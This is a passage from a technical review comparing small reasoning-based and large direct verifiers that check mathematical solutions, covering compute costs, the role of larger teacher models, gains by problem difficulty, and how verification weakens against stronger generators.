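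Self-consistency is also useful only when solutions end in short answers that a program can compare. It can't choose among proofs or find the first wrong step in an existing solution. For those tasks, the alternative to a small reasoning verifier is another verifier, so the comparison between sizes matters again.

### Comparing sizes at the same task

Kim and colleagues prompted reasoning models to act as verifiers on *ProcessBench*, without training them for the task. Each model wrote either one reasoning chain about the whole solution or a separate chain about each step, and did this once or eight times. The table shows the F1 scores of two DeepSeek models.

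| Chains | Approximate number per solution | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole solution | 1 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Eight for the whole solution | 8 | 60.9 | 77.8 |
| One for each step | 8 | 64.8 | 78.6 |
| Eight for each step | 60 | 73.7 | 82.8 |

With about 60 chains per solution, the 7B model still scored below the 32B model with one chain. If the chains were about equally long, the 7B model used more than ten times as much computation for a worse result. It only matched the Qwen team's direct 7B verifier, which scores 73.5 in a single pass.

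The 32B model matched the direct 72B verifier when it wrote a reasoning chain for each step. This needed no verifier training, but even if the chains averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would take about seven times as much compute as the direct verdict.

GenPRM-7B, trained from the same 7B DeepSeek model, scored higher with one analysis per step than the original model did with eight when it was only prompted. At 32B, GenPRM scored within a point of the prompted model, whether both used one analysis or eight. GenPRM can also run code, which the prompted models could not, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the results suggest that a 7B model needs verifier training before extra analyses are worth the compute, and that a 32B model may not.

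Kim and colleagues also asked whether it is better to generate many solutions and check them cheaply or to generate a few and check them thoroughly. Three generators wrote solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. Direct verifiers chose among up to 64 solutions and reasoning verifiers among at most eight. The 32B reasoning verifier, which combined a chain for each step with one for the whole solution, solved 52.0% of problems with eight solutions. The direct 72B verifier solved 50.6% with 64. (The paper's introduction claims a lead of 4.3 to 6.6%, but its full results put the lead over the strongest direct verifier at 1.4 points.)

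With the same combination of chains, the 7B verifier solved 50.1% with eight solutions, compared with 48.2% for the direct 72B verifier. Most of this difference came from how the solutions were divided into steps. A separate 72B model marked the end of each step for the reasoning verifiers, while the direct verifier used its usual rules, such as splitting at line breaks. Given the same divisions as the reasoning verifiers, the direct verifier reached 49.9%, practically the same as the 7B verifier.

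The 7B verifier wrote about 11 chains per solution to match the larger one. In the paper's own example, a solution is 1,000 tokens long and a chain is 3,000. At those lengths, 11 chains would take about 476 trillion operations, and a direct 72B reading would take 144 trillion. Matching the larger verifier would again require about three times as much computation, as it did with GenPRM, though both ratios rest on assumed lengths. Running the 7B verifier this way also still requires a 72B model to mark the steps, which adds another 288 trillion operations if that model reads each solution and writes it out again.

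A single chain for the whole solution needs no such marking. Using one, the 7B verifier solved 48.7% of problems with eight solutions per problem, 1.2 points less than the direct 72B verifier did with the better divisions. At the same lengths, it would need only 56 trillion operations per solution, so it suits anyone who wants to use less compute and can accept slightly lower accuracy.

### When the small verifier costs less

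The break-even point follows from the cost rule. If a small verifier writes K chains, each λ times as long as the solution, then

cost of small reasoning verifier / cost of large direct verifier = (small size / large size) × (1 + λK).

The small verifier uses less compute than the large one if λK is less than the ratio of their sizes minus one. For 7B and 72B verifiers the limit is 9.3, so the small one can write about nine times as much text as it reads. That allows nine chains as long as the solution, four that are twice as long, or two that are four times as long, as in the worked example. If the chains grow in proportion to the solution, its length doesn't affect the comparison.

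If the larger verifier also has to reason, the small one can generate many more chains before it uses as much compute. When each chain is four times as long as the solution, a 7B verifier can generate 12 chains with less compute than a 72B verifier needs for one, or five with less than a 32B verifier needs for one. This is the more relevant comparison for hard proofs that no direct verifier can check well.

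Recent training may also have made it easier for a small reasoning verifier to beat a larger direct one. With one reasoning chain, the 4B verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on human labels outscores the direct 72B verifier on *ProcessBench*. For a 500-token solution, it could write 8,500 tokens before using as much compute as the 72B verifier. However, the 72B verifier dates from 2025, and a direct model of the same size with newer training might score higher. The 4B verifier also fell far behind the large commercial models on harder tests, so its compute savings are of little use to someone who needs to check work that difficult.

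## How much of the small verifier's skill comes from a larger teacher?

The cost rule counts only the computation a verifier uses when it runs, so it leaves out any computation a larger model used to help train it. Small verifiers often learn by imitating rationales, the written explanations behind each verdict, and those rationales often come from a larger model. If a 7B verifier trained this way matches a 72B one, reasoning may have made up for having fewer parameters, or the small verifier may have learned some of its skill from the larger model.

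A company that checks millions of solutions may not care how much of a small verifier's skill comes from a larger teacher, since it pays for the teacher once. The question matters more for scalable oversight, because the best teacher available may be the model that needs checking.

### The teachers behind three verifiers

A larger model can write the rationales, supply or filter the labels, or teach the small model to reason before it is trained as a verifier. The table shows these influences for the three reasoning verifiers described earlier.

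| Verifier | Author of the rationales | Filter on the rationales | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRM-CoT, 2B to 9B (grade-school problems) | Gemini 1.0 Pro, shown a reference solution | correctness of the whole solution | Gemma |
| GenPRM, 1.5B to 32B | QwQ-32B | step labels from sampled completions | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
| ThinkPRM, 1.5B to 14B | QwQ-32B-Preview | human step labels | distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
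| ThinkPRM, 32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | human step labels | QwQ-32B-Preview |

GenPRM had larger teachers at every stage. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote its training analyses and programs, and gave the verdicts that Zhao and colleagues used to discard half of the data. GenPRM's starting models were distilled, meaning that DeepSeek had trained these small models on text written by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. GenPRM-7B had therefore learned from a model more than four times its size and, indirectly, from one almost a hundred times its size. The direct 72B verifier that it outscored was also trained on labels that came partly from a stronger model's judgements, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

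ThinkPRM probably learned little mathematics from the 1,000 chains it was trained on. They average 1,037 tokens, or about a million in all, and 92% of their step labels are "correct". Before this training, the 14B student already scored 72.8 on the OlympiadBench solutions by the F1 measure that Khalifa and colleagues used, while its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 50.6 with the same prompt. The student more likely learned to complete a check and state its verdicts properly. Its ability to do the checking would then come mostly from its earlier training on DeepSeek-R1's text, so it would still depend on a larger teacher even if QwQ-32B-Preview were removed from the procedure.

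Zhang and colleagues write that their GenRM results on mathematics "do not require a more capable model" to produce the rationales. They mean more capable than the generator, because Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales about them. Gemini is still a larger teacher for the Gemma models that learned from it, which the same paper describes as less capable. The claim is useful for oversight because it suggests that a model can write adequate training material about solutions from its own level, but it does not show that a small verifier can do without a larger teacher.

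Gemini was also given the reference solutions, which the verifiers are not. Without them, many of its rationales were poor even after filtering, because a guess at "Yes" or "No" passes the filter half the time. Using the reference solutions significantly improved the trained verifier. Part of what the Gemma verifiers learned therefore came from these solutions, which may help explain how they outperformed Gemini when it had only a prompt.

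### Does the direct control isolate reasoning?

With one reasoning chain, GenPRM-7B scored 75.2 on *ProcessBench*, against 60.0 for the direct verifier trained on the same examples without rationales. Both were trained on the same labels, after the same filtering by QwQ-32B, so better labels cannot explain the difference.

The rationales can explain the result in more than one way. They showed the verifier how to reason through a solution before giving a verdict. They also contained QwQ-32B's knowledge, such as which theorem applies to a step, what the correct value is, or which quick test exposes an error. A rationale also provides hundreds of words to learn from, compared with one for a label, so the direct version may have had too few examples.

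Zhao and colleagues also made the 7B verifier trained on full rationales skip the written analysis and write only a program before each verdict. With eight votes, its score fell from 80.5 to 66.5. When the system did not run the programs either, the score fell further, to 61.5, hardly better than the direct version. Some of the loss must come from the unfamiliar format, but probably not much, because a verifier trained on programs alone scored only about 3 points higher under the same two conditions. QwQ-32B's analyses therefore seem to have given the small model little skill that it could use without writing its own analysis, though they may have given it knowledge that it can use only by writing one.

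A larger teacher's rationales do not always help. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 verifications, mostly written by Qwen3-32B. One version lists a verdict for every step, and the other explains each verdict before giving it. The table shows both versions' *ProcessBench* scores for three ways of producing the training data.

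| Training data from Qwen3-32B | Verdicts only | Explanations and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One verification per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, with the right answer shown | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Sixteen verifications, with a vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The version without explanations did better each time, but the version with explanations was more useful as a source of rewards for training a generator, which then averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems instead of 44.1%. This project started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, whereas GenPRM started from models that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. That earlier training may be why explanations helped GenPRM, but the two projects also differed in their data and their use of code.

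### Training without a stronger teacher

The simplest way to remove the larger model is to have a program write the rationales. Zhang and colleagues did this for two tasks, sorting words and joining the last letters of a list of words. They trained a 2B Gemma model on lists of two to four words and tested it on lists of five and six. Best-of-N with this verifier raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as with a perfect verifier, and the reasoning verifier selected solutions better than the direct one. So a small model can gain from reasoning without training on a larger model's text. But the program already contained a complete and correct procedure for these tasks, and nobody can write such a program for olympiad proofs.

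Reinforcement learning needs no rationales. The verifier writes several chains of reasoning about a solution, and training makes the chains that end in a correct verdict more likely. *RL Tango* (2025) applies this to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no further training in following instructions or reasoning. The verifier earns one reward when its final verdict agrees with the answer key and another for using the right format, but it never receives step labels. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote solutions used to train the generator, so it influenced the solutions that the verifier judged during training, though it wrote no verifications.

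The Tango verifier averages 43.9 on *ProcessBench*, 11 points more than a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 31 fewer than GenPRM-7B with one chain. The paper emphasises that the verifier beats the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct by about 5 points on each of the two olympiad subsets. The verifier's average is slightly lower, though, because the larger model does much better on the grade-school subset. In 2025, then, a 7B verifier trained without a stronger teacher scored far below one that had a stronger teacher, although the two also started from different models.

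Fan and colleagues have since obtained far higher scores with a similar method, called TIPS. Their verifier writes a chain of thought, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Training rewards only the final verdict, but this also changes how the verifier reasons and labels steps. Training on just 3,200 solutions with known outcomes raised the *ProcessBench* score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2, about 7 points above the direct 72B verifier.

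They also trained direct verifiers from a second 4B model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which gives a comparison of reasoning and direct verification with no larger teacher during verifier training:

| Method, all on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | How it judges | Training labels | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | reasoning | none | 63.8 |
| ImplicitPRM | direct | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
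| AutoPSV | direct | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| SCAN | direct | step labels from sampled completions | 61.7 |
| TIPS | reasoning | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |

With outcome labels alone, the reasoning verifier beat the better direct verifier by 32 points, using about one-sixtieth of the data. It also beat the direct verifier trained on step labels by 16 points. This is better evidence that reasoning itself helps than GenPRM's control, because no larger model's rationales were used. But the methods differ in more than reasoning, and the direct verifiers are not strong, since all three score below the same model with only a prompt.

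Why would a reward for the final verdict improve the step labels? Fan and colleagues argue that a verifier often has to find the wrong step in order to know that the solution is wrong. They express this as a lower bound:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the chain, Y is the true step labels, D is the true outcome, and R is what the model has computed before it writes the chain. The left side is the information, in bits, that the chain adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it writes the chain. H_b(P_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e, the verifier's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

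Suppose these uncertainties are 0.8 bits at the start and 0.1 at the end, and the verifier errs on 10% of solutions, so the middle term is 0.47. The chain must then carry at least 0.23 bits about the steps. This is a weak guarantee, since identifying the wrong step among eight equally likely ones takes 3 bits. The bound explains why the method can work, but only the benchmark provides evidence that it finds errors well.

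The result also qualifies Khalifa and colleagues' finding that chains filtered only by their last verdict make poor training data. They trained a 1.5B model to imitate the chains that passed the filter. Fan and colleagues expect their method to work less well when the starting model is weak or when steps and outcomes are only loosely connected. In their tests on software agents, where a task can succeed despite a bad step, two 4B models and an 8B model gained only 2.5 to 5.4 points in average accuracy, which fits the second expectation.

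### What the starting model already knew

TIPS succeeded without a stronger model teaching its verifiers to verify, but they may well have learned to reason from one. The Qwen team's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes training the family's smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. Fan and colleagues used later releases, which were probably trained in a similar way.

The scores before training suggest that the small verifier already had much of the skill. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 70.1 on solutions to competition problems but only 52.1 on solutions to grade-school ones. A model that can check competition solutions should be able to check grade-school solutions, so it was probably applying the wrong standard or giving its answers in the wrong form. After training, it scored 89.5 on the grade-school set. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-4B scored 74.3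 overall, 14 points above Fan and colleagues' starting score. Some of the 25-point gain from TIPS therefore probably came from drawing out an ability that a better prompt would also have revealed.

Tango's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had far less training in reasoning, and its verifier scored far lower. We would expect this if much of the small verifiers' success comes from reasoning skills learned from larger models. But Qwen2.5-7B is also older, and Tango used a different training procedure, so we can't tell from this comparison how much those skills contribute.

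### Changing only the teacher

A cleaner experiment would start with one small model and one set of solutions with fixed step labels, preferably from people. A researcher would train three verifiers from it: a direct one, one that learns from rationales the small model wrote itself, and one that learns from a much larger model's rationales. If their scores are D, S and L, then

gain from reasoning without a larger teacher = S − D

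gain from the larger teacher = L − S.

GenPRM's control shows that L − D is 15.2 points, but it doesn't measure S, the score of a self-taught version. Reasoning would account for 12 of those points if S were 72, while the teacher would account for most of them if S were 63.

Rahman and colleagues came closest to this by replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the student's own starting model, as the source of the training data.

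| Verifications per solution | Taught by the 32B model | Taught by its own starting model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| Sixteen, with a vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.1 |

The larger teacher added 2 or 3 points, a difference that chance could just barely explain on a benchmark of this size. Voting added more than 3 points with either teacher. With sixteen votes, the self-taught verifier scored higher than the one that learned from single verifications by the 32B model. However, producing its data would take about seven times as much computation if the verifications were equally long. The self-taught verifier also beat a prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2.

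This is encouraging for small models, but it leaves the main question open. The scores appear to come from the version that gives verdicts without explanations, so they compare the two teachers' labels, not their rationales. Rahman and colleagues also didn't hold the labels fixed when they changed the teacher.

Fixed labels would also make the small model's training set easier than the larger model's, because the small model will more often write an acceptable rationale for an easy solution than for a hard one. The researcher could avoid this by keeping only solutions for which both models wrote an acceptable rationale, but that would discard many of the hard ones, where the teacher may matter most. If a step depends on a theorem that the small model never learned, only the larger model's rationales can supply that theorem. The self-taught verifier might then match the teacher-trained one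 on average and still recover fewer of the gap steps.

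## Does reasoning help most on the hardest steps?

A small verifier can match a larger one's average score and still miss the errors that people use the larger one to catch. The comparisons so far report averages, but several also separate easy problems from hard ones. If reasoning makes up for missing parameters, it should help on the problems that a small model struggles to answer without reasoning.

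### Gains by difficulty

Zhao and colleagues observe that voting helps GenPRM more on harder problems. The table shows the change in its F1, in points, on each part of *ProcessBench* when it uses eight votes instead of one chain.

| GenPRM size | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −1.5 | +7.8 | +10.2 | +8.0 |
| 7B | +2.3 | +5.4 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| 32B | +2.0 | +4.6 | +6.1 | +7.3 |

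(One table in the paper gives the 1.5B model 81.0 on GSM8K with eight votes, which would be a huge gain, but that is the 7B model's score. The 1.5B model's accuracies, 34.8% on flawed solutions and 97.4% on correct ones, give an F1 of 51.3.)

At every size, voting helps least on the grade-school problems. Differences of a point or two among the other three subsets could easily be due to chance. GenPRM also generates more text for harder problems. When scoring solutions for best-of-N, it averaged 2,771 tokens per solution on MATH and 4,113 on AIME 2024. Eight votes on an olympiad solution therefore probably involve more reasoning than eight votes on a grade-school one.

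Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GenRM-CoT. They trained verifiers on grade-school problems and used them to choose among sampled answers to questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The table shows the percentage of questions solved.

| Subject | Direct verifier | Reasoning verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 90.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 |
| High-school mathematics | 74.8 | 76.1 | 1.3 |
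| College mathematics | 53.0 | 56.1 | 3.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 50.0 | 53.5 | 3.5 |

The abstract algebra exam has only 100 questions, so the largest gain is three or four questions.

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a direct verifier at each level of difficulty. ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly at levels 3 to 5 of the five in MATH-500 and levels 2 to 4 of the four they defined for the GPQA physics questions. They based the physics levels on how often the generator solved each question in 32 attempts. The comparison used 100 mathematics problems and 86 physics questions, or about 20 per level on average, so one problem changes a level's accuracy by about five points.

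### Room to improve, and longer solutions

Some of the larger gain on harder subjects would appear even if reasoning helped equally with every step, because the direct verifier leaves more points to gain there. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it leaves 9.4 points on elementary mathematics and 50 on abstract algebra. Reasoning gains a similar share of the available points, about 5% in elementary and high-school mathematics and about 7% in the two harder subjects.

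With the same adjustment, GenPRM-7B still gains least on grade-school problems, but its gain no longer grows from competition problems to olympiad ones. Eight votes close 11% of the distance to a perfect score on GSM8K, 27% on MATH, 22% on OlympiadBench and 23% on Omni-MATH.

The 1.5B model, however, scored 52.8 on GSM8K with one chain, lower than on any other subset, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why voting did not help. All of GenPRM's training problems came from MATH, so the model may have had trouble with the everyday situations in grade-school word problems, even though people find these problems easy.

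Best-of-N also complicates this question because almost any verifier will lead to the right answer on an easy problem that the generator solves in 30 of 32 attempts. One verifier can show an advantage over another only when the attempts include some right answers and many wrong ones, which tends to happen on problems that are harder for the generator.

Harder problems also have longer solutions, and length can magnify a constant improvement. Suppose that a direct verifier wrongly rejects 4% of correct steps, that reasoning halves this to 2%, and that mistakes on different steps are independent. The verifier accepts a correct solution only if it accepts every step:

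| Steps in the solution | Accepted without reasoning | Accepted with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96⁵ = 82% | 0.98⁵ = 90% | 9 points |
| 12 | 0.96¹² = 61% | 0.98¹² = 78% | 17 points |

The gain nearly doubles even though reasoning helps each step by the same amount. Voting raises GenPRM-7B's accuracy on correct solutions by 2.9 points on GSM8K, 4.6 on MATH, 6.9 on OlympiadBench and 7.7 on Omni-MATH, which is compatible with reasoning helping each step equally.

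*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses solution length as a rough measure of difficulty. With QwQ-32B as the underlying model, its verification method, ParaStepVerifier, improves on a prompted judge's F1 by 17.5% for solutions with more than seven steps and by 28.6% for those with more than nine. These percentages are relative to the judge's own score, which probably falls as solutions get longer, so the larger percentage may not mean a larger gain in points. For example, rises from 70 to 82 (17%) and from 42 to 54 (29%) are both 12 points.

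### The first chain helps on easy problems too

Voting shows what extra reasoning adds to a verifier that already reasons. Comparing a single GenPRM-7B chain with the direct 7B verifier trained on the same labels shows what the first chain adds. F1 rises by 14.8 points on GSM8K, 14.5 on MATH, 17.7 on OlympiadBench and 13.9 on Omni-MATH. These gains show no clear trend with problem difficulty, and chance could account for the differences between them. As a share of the gap between the direct verifier's F1 and 100, the gain is smallest on Omni-MATH, at 32%, compared with about 40% on the others.

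The F1 scores combine two patterns that run in opposite directions:

| Gain in accuracy from one chain | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | +15.0 | +18.7 | +23.5 | +18.0 |
| Correct solutions | +12.6 | +7.0 | +7.0 | +4.8 |

Reasoning improves error detection more on hard solutions than on easy ones, but it reduces false alarms more on easy solutions. Both trends are uncertain because GSM8K contributes only about 200 solutions of each kind. Still, the first row is better evidence for the hypothesis than the F1 scores, because it measures error detection, where the direct verifier is weakest.

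Other verifiers show different patterns. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, four votes raise the F1 of Qwen3-8B, prompted without special training, by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH, 2.0 on OlympiadBench and 1.0 on Omni-MATH, which reverses GenPRM's order. The single chain always used the most probable next token, while the four chains were random samples, so this experiment and GenPRM's do not measure quite the same thing. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gains on MATH and Omni-MATH and loses on the other two. Zhang and colleagues also found that their reasoning verifier did especially well on competition problems in prealgebra, algebra and precalculus, and prealgebra is among the easiest subjects in that collection.

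Whether reasoning helps on a step may depend on whether the step needs explicit checking, rather than on how hard it is. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examines individual cases in which a model judges answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning helps when the verdict depends on explicit checking, as it often does in mathematics and programming. It adds little when the better answer is obvious on the surface, and it can do harm when it brings in irrelevant considerations. A step in an easy problem may need more explicit checking than a step in an olympiad proof.

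A verifier can write out an analysis of a step without actually checking it. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* gives an example in which a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B writes an analysis of the step but repeats the wrong result and accepts it. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal values at the paragraph break before the analysis, pushing them in the direction associated with rejecting steps, the model calculated −16 + 100 = 84 and found the error. On the MATH subset, the most effective adjustment of this kind reduced wrongly accepted solutions by a third.

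The model could evidently do the arithmetic, so neither its size nor a lack of space to work through the problem explains the miss. The researchers infer that the model already leans toward accepting or rejecting a step before it writes about it, and that the reasoning chain sometimes only justifies that leaning. Voting may correct few of these errors if most chains start with the same leaning.

### What the averages say about recovery

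A breakdown by problem cannot show whether reasoning helps the small verifier judge the gap steps, which the larger direct verifier gets right and the small direct verifier gets wrong. An olympiad solution contains many routine steps, and its first error may be a subtraction mistake. Reasoning could therefore raise the score on olympiad solutions entirely by catching errors that take no advanced mathematics to detect.

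The published accuracies do set some limits. Multiplying them by the number of flawed solutions gives the approximate number in which each verifier finds the first wrong step:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flawed solutions | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Direct 7B, GenPRM's training data | 109 | 332 | 296 | 345 |
| Qwen team's direct 7B | 149 | 404 | 368 | 419 |
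| Qwen team's direct 72B | 163 | 441 | 449 | 492 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight votes | 144 | 478 | 489 | 531 |

The clearest sign that GenPRM-7B does not fully replace a larger verifier comes from GSM8K, which has the easiest problems. The direct 72B verifier finds 19 more errors there than GenPRM-7B does with eight votes, so it must catch at least 19 errors that GenPRM-7B misses.

On the other three subsets, GenPRM finds more errors than the 72B verifier, but its recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. On MATH, the Qwen team's larger verifier finds 37 more errors than its smaller one, so the gap contains at least 37 errors. If it contains exactly 37, the 116 errors that GenPRM misses on MATH could include all of them or none. The same is true on the two olympiad subsets.

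The totals give a lower bound on how many of the small direct verifier's misses reasoning corrects. On MATH, the direct 7B verifier trained on GenPRM's data misses 262 errors, and GenPRM finds 146 more errors in total. GenPRM must therefore catch at least 146 of those 262, or 56%. The corresponding minimum is 36% on GSM8K, 53% on OlympiadBench and 45% on Omni-MATH. So reasoning with eight votes corrects a substantial share of what a direct verifier misses, even on hard problems. It is unknown how many of those errors a larger direct verifier would also have caught.

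### Verdicts that change with reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports how individual verdicts change when a judge's thinking mode is on, although the items are not steps in a solution. In its category of reasoning tasks:

| | Right with thinking | Wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right without thinking | 79.85% | 1.72% |
| Wrong without thinking | 16.58% | 1.86% |

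Thinking raised the judge's average accuracy from 81.6% to 96.4%. It corrected about 90% of the judge's wrong verdicts and made about 2% of its right ones wrong. In a category of difficult chat questions, 22.5% of verdicts were right only with thinking, whereas in the ordinary chat category 93.4% were right both with and without it. These figures support the view that reasoning helps more where direct judgement fails more often. They don't include a larger judge, so a recovery rate can't be calculated from them.

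*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares weaker and stronger judges. On its harder set of questions, instructing Qwen3-30B to give a verdict without an explanation made its verdicts much less consistent with one another, a degradation of 52%. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, stayed about as consistent or became more so. This fits the idea that a weaker model has to write out reasoning that a stronger one can do without. But consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

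### A test of recovery

A proper test would give the same steps, labelled by human experts, to a small direct verifier, to the same small model reasoning with perhaps 1, 8 and 32 chains, and to a large model with and without reasoning. The test should use only the steps up to and including the first error in each solution, because whether later steps are correct is often debatable.

The direct and reasoning verifiers at each size should share a starting model and training labels. Otherwise, any difference between them may reflect training as well as reasoning. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a study of logical problem solving, has this problem with one of its three models. It pairs each model's answers to 1,379 problems with and without thinking, but the two sets of answers for Qwen3-30B come from separately released versions of the model.

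The study's way of counting is useful, though. It records the number of answers that thinking corrects, n₀₁, and the number that it spoils, n₁₀, as well as the change in accuracy:

change in percentage points = 100 × (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / n

Accuracy would rise by 14.5 points if thinking corrected 300 of the 1,379 answers and made 100 correct ones wrong, or if it corrected 200 and made none wrong. In the first case, the verifier would be a riskier replacement because it would misjudge many steps that the small direct verifier judged correctly.

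The choice of small direct verifier also matters. On MATH, the direct 7B verifier trained on GenPRM's data finds 109 fewer errors than the direct 72B verifier, while the Qwen team's 7B verifier finds only 37 fewer. A weak small verifier misses errors that it would have caught with better training, so catching them through reasoning is little evidence that reasoning can substitute for size. The small direct verifier should therefore be trained as well as possible.

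Some recovery will happen by luck, because a step can land in the gap when the small verifier narrowly misses it or the large one narrowly catches it. To measure this, the researcher could train a second copy of each direct verifier from a different random starting point. The second small copy will judge some gap steps correctly without reasoning, and the second large copy will miss some. Let P be the share that the second small copy gets right, C the share that the second large copy gets right, and R the share that the small reasoning verifier gets right. Then

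adjusted recovery = (R − P) / (C − P).

With P = 25%, C = 85% and R = 65%, adjusted recovery is (65 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 40/60, or 67%. A value of 0% means reasoning recovers no more gap steps than retraining does, and 100% means it recovers as many as another large direct verifier. Like the raw rate, adjusted recovery should be calculated separately for wrong and correct steps.

Steps also need their own measure of difficulty. Experts could record whether checking each step takes a long calculation, attention to a small detail, or knowledge of a particular theorem. If reasoning helps by letting a small model perform more operations in sequence, adjusted recovery should be highest for steps that need a long calculation and lowest for steps that need a theorem, which a small model may never have learned.

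*ProcessBench* is large enough for a first estimate. Across its four subsets, the Qwen team's 72B verifier finds at least 205 more errors than its 7B verifier. With 205 gap errors, a raw recovery rate of 60% would have a standard error of 3.4 points. GSM8K may contribute as few as 14 of those errors, and the standard error for that subset alone would then be 13 points. A breakdown by type of step would therefore need more data, which benchmarks with harder proofs could supply.

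The results would strongly support substitution if adjusted recovery were close to 100% on both easy and hard steps, few verdicts were spoiled, and running the chains took less compute than running the large direct verifier. They would offer little support if F1 rose with more votes while adjusted recovery stayed flat or fell, because the extra votes would then be improving verdicts on other steps. This could well happen if most chains misjudge the gap steps.

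Comparison with a large reasoning verifier is a stricter test. The researcher would define a second gap as the steps that the large reasoning verifier judges correctly and the small direct verifier misjudges. A small reasoning verifier might recover nearly all of the first gap, between the small and large direct verifiers, but much less of the second. In that case, it could replace a large direct verifier but not a large reasoning one.

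## Can a small verifier check the work of a stronger model?

The solutions in *ProcessBench* come from open models released in 2024, and many current verifiers are better at mathematics than those models. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the generator is stronger than the verifier. A small verifier that finds most of a weak generator's mistakes may still miss most of the mistakes a strong generator makes.

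### Errors get harder to catch as the generator improves

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models, each of which both solved problems and checked solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the fifteenth was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. As a verifier, a model read a problem and a solution, wrote an explanation, and gave a verdict on the whole solution. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

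The verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was better at solving problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once in 64 attempts, so easier problems cannot explain the difference. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same decline, and so did Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that Zhou and colleagues tested separately.

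Weak generators often make mistakes that are visible in the written solution. In one problem, Paul and Jesse each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd if exactly one of them chooses 2. It then added the probability of that case, 10/36, to those of the even cases, got 1/36 + 10/36 + 25/36 = 1, and concluded that the sum is always even. The correct answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. To catch the mistake, the verifier only had to notice that the solution counted a case as even after saying it was odd.

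Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for surface errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in solutions from stronger generators. When a strong generator is wrong, the rest of its solution more often follows consistently from one early mistake, such as an overlooked case.

Some of the decline may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, a strong generator will tend to give the right answer, and a verifier that accepts it will be scored as mistaken. A weak generator's answer to the same problem is more likely to be actually wrong. But faulty keys would have to be very common among the selected problems to explain a fall from 68% to 17%.

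### Verifiers that solve the problem again

Problem difficulty had a different effect from generator strength. On harder problems, the verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found a reason in the verifiers' explanations. Verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's, and on hard problems their own answer is more often wrong.

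In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. How likely are the bags to end up with the same contents? Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. A 3B generator got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, decided that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had moved, gave the answer as 1/5, and rejected the correct solution. (Its own reasoning would give 1/6.)

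The 39.1% figure quoted earlier comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which judged GPT-4o's explanations for its wrongful rejections on hard problems and found that this share contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Re-solving the problem is therefore a major cause of these rejections, but more than half of them must have some other cause.

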